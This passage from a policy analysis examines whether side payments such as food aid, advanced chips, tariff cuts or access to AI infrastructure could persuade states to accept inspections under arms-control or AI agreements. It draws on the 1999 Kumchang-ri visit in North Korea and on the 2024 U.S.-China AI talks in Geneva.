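Suppose a state expects to gain 10 from an agreement and lose 12 from inspections. It will refuse no matter how good the monitors are, but an offer worth more than 2 would turn its net loss into a net gain.

A payment only slightly above 2 would rarely be enough. With a payment of 3, the state's net gain would be 1. If it put *q* at 0.2 and *L* at 100, its tolerance would be 5 per cent, so it would still need a 95 per cent chance of detecting cheating by the other side. If its monitors had only a 75 per cent chance of detecting cheating, it would expect to lose 5 from missed violations and would need a payment of at least 7.

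The other government may be unable to give that much. If its net gain is 8 before an expected loss of 5 from missed violations, it can give up no more than 3. The two can agree only if they find something that the giver values at 3 or less and the recipient values at 7 or more. Surplus food for a hungry country might qualify.

### Food aid and an empty tunnel

In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. North Korea had agreed four years earlier to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and new reactors. When the United States asked to see the site, North Korea demanded $300 million but later accepted food aid instead, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*.

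The Arms Control Association reported that North Korea dropped its demand for cash in March 1999 and that the United States agreed to help it grow potatoes. Washington insisted that its much larger food shipments were strictly humanitarian, not a payment. Some of the food would probably have come anyway, since North Korea was suffering from famine and the UN World Food Programme had appealed for help in April. But Washington had signalled as part of the March deal that it would increase food aid, and it announced 400,000 tons on 17 May, according to the Acronym Institute. The American inspectors arrived the next day. NTI puts the food that followed the inspection at 600,000 tons, worth about 300 million dollars, the sum North Korea had first demanded.

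The fourteen-member American team worked at the site from 20 to 22 May (Rubin 1999, *US Verdict on North Korean Facility*). It found a large, empty tunnel complex and concluded that this was not a nuclear site, though officials remained unsure what North Korea had meant to put there. A second team visited a year later and found the tunnels unchanged (Reeker 2000, *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility*). GAO's *Foreign Assistance* (2000) describes a project that combined seed potatoes with 100,000 tonnes of food for labourers. GAO found that the first potato harvest was about 3,000 tonnes, mostly in poor condition, when 8,400 to 12,600 tonnes had been possible.

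A state that can sell access to a suspicious tunnel has a reason to dig another. North Korea had received food for opening an empty site, and its state news agency boasted that the visit had embarrassed the United States. At a U.S. congressional hearing, a speaker complained that American aid was growing along with the range of North Korea's missiles, and that the North Korean government had diverted at least $11 million worth of fuel.

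This objection is strongest against a separate payment for each disputed visit. If a tunnel costs 1 to dig and a visit earns 5, obstruction is profitable. If the state instead receives 5 every year for belonging to an agreement, and the payment stops when it refuses an inspection, obstruction loses it money. The Iran agreement worked more like the second arrangement, because refusing access could bring the sanctions back. At Kumchang-ri, the Americans had no agreed right to enter and had to negotiate for one after their suspicions became public. The visit probably helped to preserve the 1994 freeze, which would have been worth a large amount of food aid. But the visit cleared only one site, and in 2010 North Korea showed visiting Americans a plant for enriching uranium, another route to a bomb.

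### What China asked for in Geneva

Chips are the obvious side payment for China, and some reports suggest Beijing has already asked for them. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 (date from Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma*, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reports that the Chinese delegates refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its controls on advanced chips. 1news.az's *US, China and artificial intelligence* repeats the claim but credits The Economist, so it adds no independent support.

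Other accounts support a weaker version of this claim. The Americans who spoke to the Los Angeles Times recalled the Chinese side turning quickly to export controls, and Singer writes that the Chinese delegates wanted the controls lifted. Beijing's summary of the meeting recorded an objection to American restrictions on Chinese AI. None of these sources describes a formal precondition, and Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, did not mention chips in his interview with WVIA.

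China almost certainly raised chip controls in Geneva, but there is only weak evidence that it refused to discuss anything else until they were lifted. Its later conduct also suggests that any such condition was flexible. In November 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, and in 2026 Beijing resumed talks on AI while the United States was still withholding its most advanced chips. If China did set that condition, it may have been an opening position, like North Korea's demand for 300 million dollars.

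### Why chips are an awkward payment

There appears to be no detailed public proposal to exchange chips for inspections, but several writers have rejected the general idea. Singer argues that the United States should refuse any "chips for safety" deal in 2026, as it did in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander also oppose giving China more powerful chips in return for limits on its open models, and want to keep export controls out of the safety talks.

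Chips would help China train the systems that an AI limit is meant to prevent, whereas food did not directly help North Korea build a reactor. Suppose the more trusting government in the first worked example supplied chips as a side payment, and this raised its loss from a missed violation from 100 to 150. Even if supplying the chips did it no other harm, its tolerance would fall from 40 to 27 per cent, and it would need a 73 per cent chance of detection instead of 60. Supplying chips would also shorten the American lead. In Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, Bessent doubts that the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were well ahead. An official who thinks the talks depend on the lead is unlikely to give up part of it to secure them.

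The best argument for offering chips is that they could improve monitoring. The United States could deliver them only to registered data centres, with location tracking and records of their use. If they replaced chips that Huawei would otherwise have made, inspectors could account for more of China's compute. If the United States delivered the chips in instalments, it could stop if China refused an inspection, although it couldn't recover those already delivered. Renting China computing power in data centres abroad would be easier to reverse. But both arrangements would make Chinese companies dependent on a supplier that could cut them off, so China would value the offer less.

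The United States has also begun to allow sales of some of these chips without asking for anything on safety. Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, a blog post citing Reuters, describes a January 2026 rule that put a 25 per cent tariff on Nvidia's H200 chips bound for China. By May, Washington had reportedly cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each. But Beijing told its companies to pause their orders and buy Chinese chips instead. In September, trade in the licensed chips was still stalled, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. China might still want the more advanced chips that Washington withholds, but those would add the most to the danger of a missed violation.

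Better access to the American market through lower tariffs would not add computing power, and it might be worth a lot to Beijing. American consumers would gain from cheaper imports, so the net cost to the United States could be fairly small. But the benefits would go mainly to Chinese exporters, while the security services would have to admit the inspectors. Although Xi could overrule the security services, a concession does little to reduce opposition within a government if it benefits the wrong part of it. American presidents face the same problem when they offer concessions to win senators' votes.

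Linking inspections to trade would also expose them to every trade dispute. According to *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma*, China ended climate discussions in 2022 over an unrelated quarrel, a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. If inspectors were given access to data centres in exchange for lower tariffs, a new American tariff on steel could end the inspections.

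Scher and colleagues suggest a payment more closely related to AI. Members would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would impose sanctions on some that still refused to join. A country could run approved models in monitored data centres without owning the chips, so this access would add little to its ability to train a forbidden system and would end if it left the agreement. The offer might attract a country with few chips of its own, but China already has a large AI industry and would have much less reason to accept.
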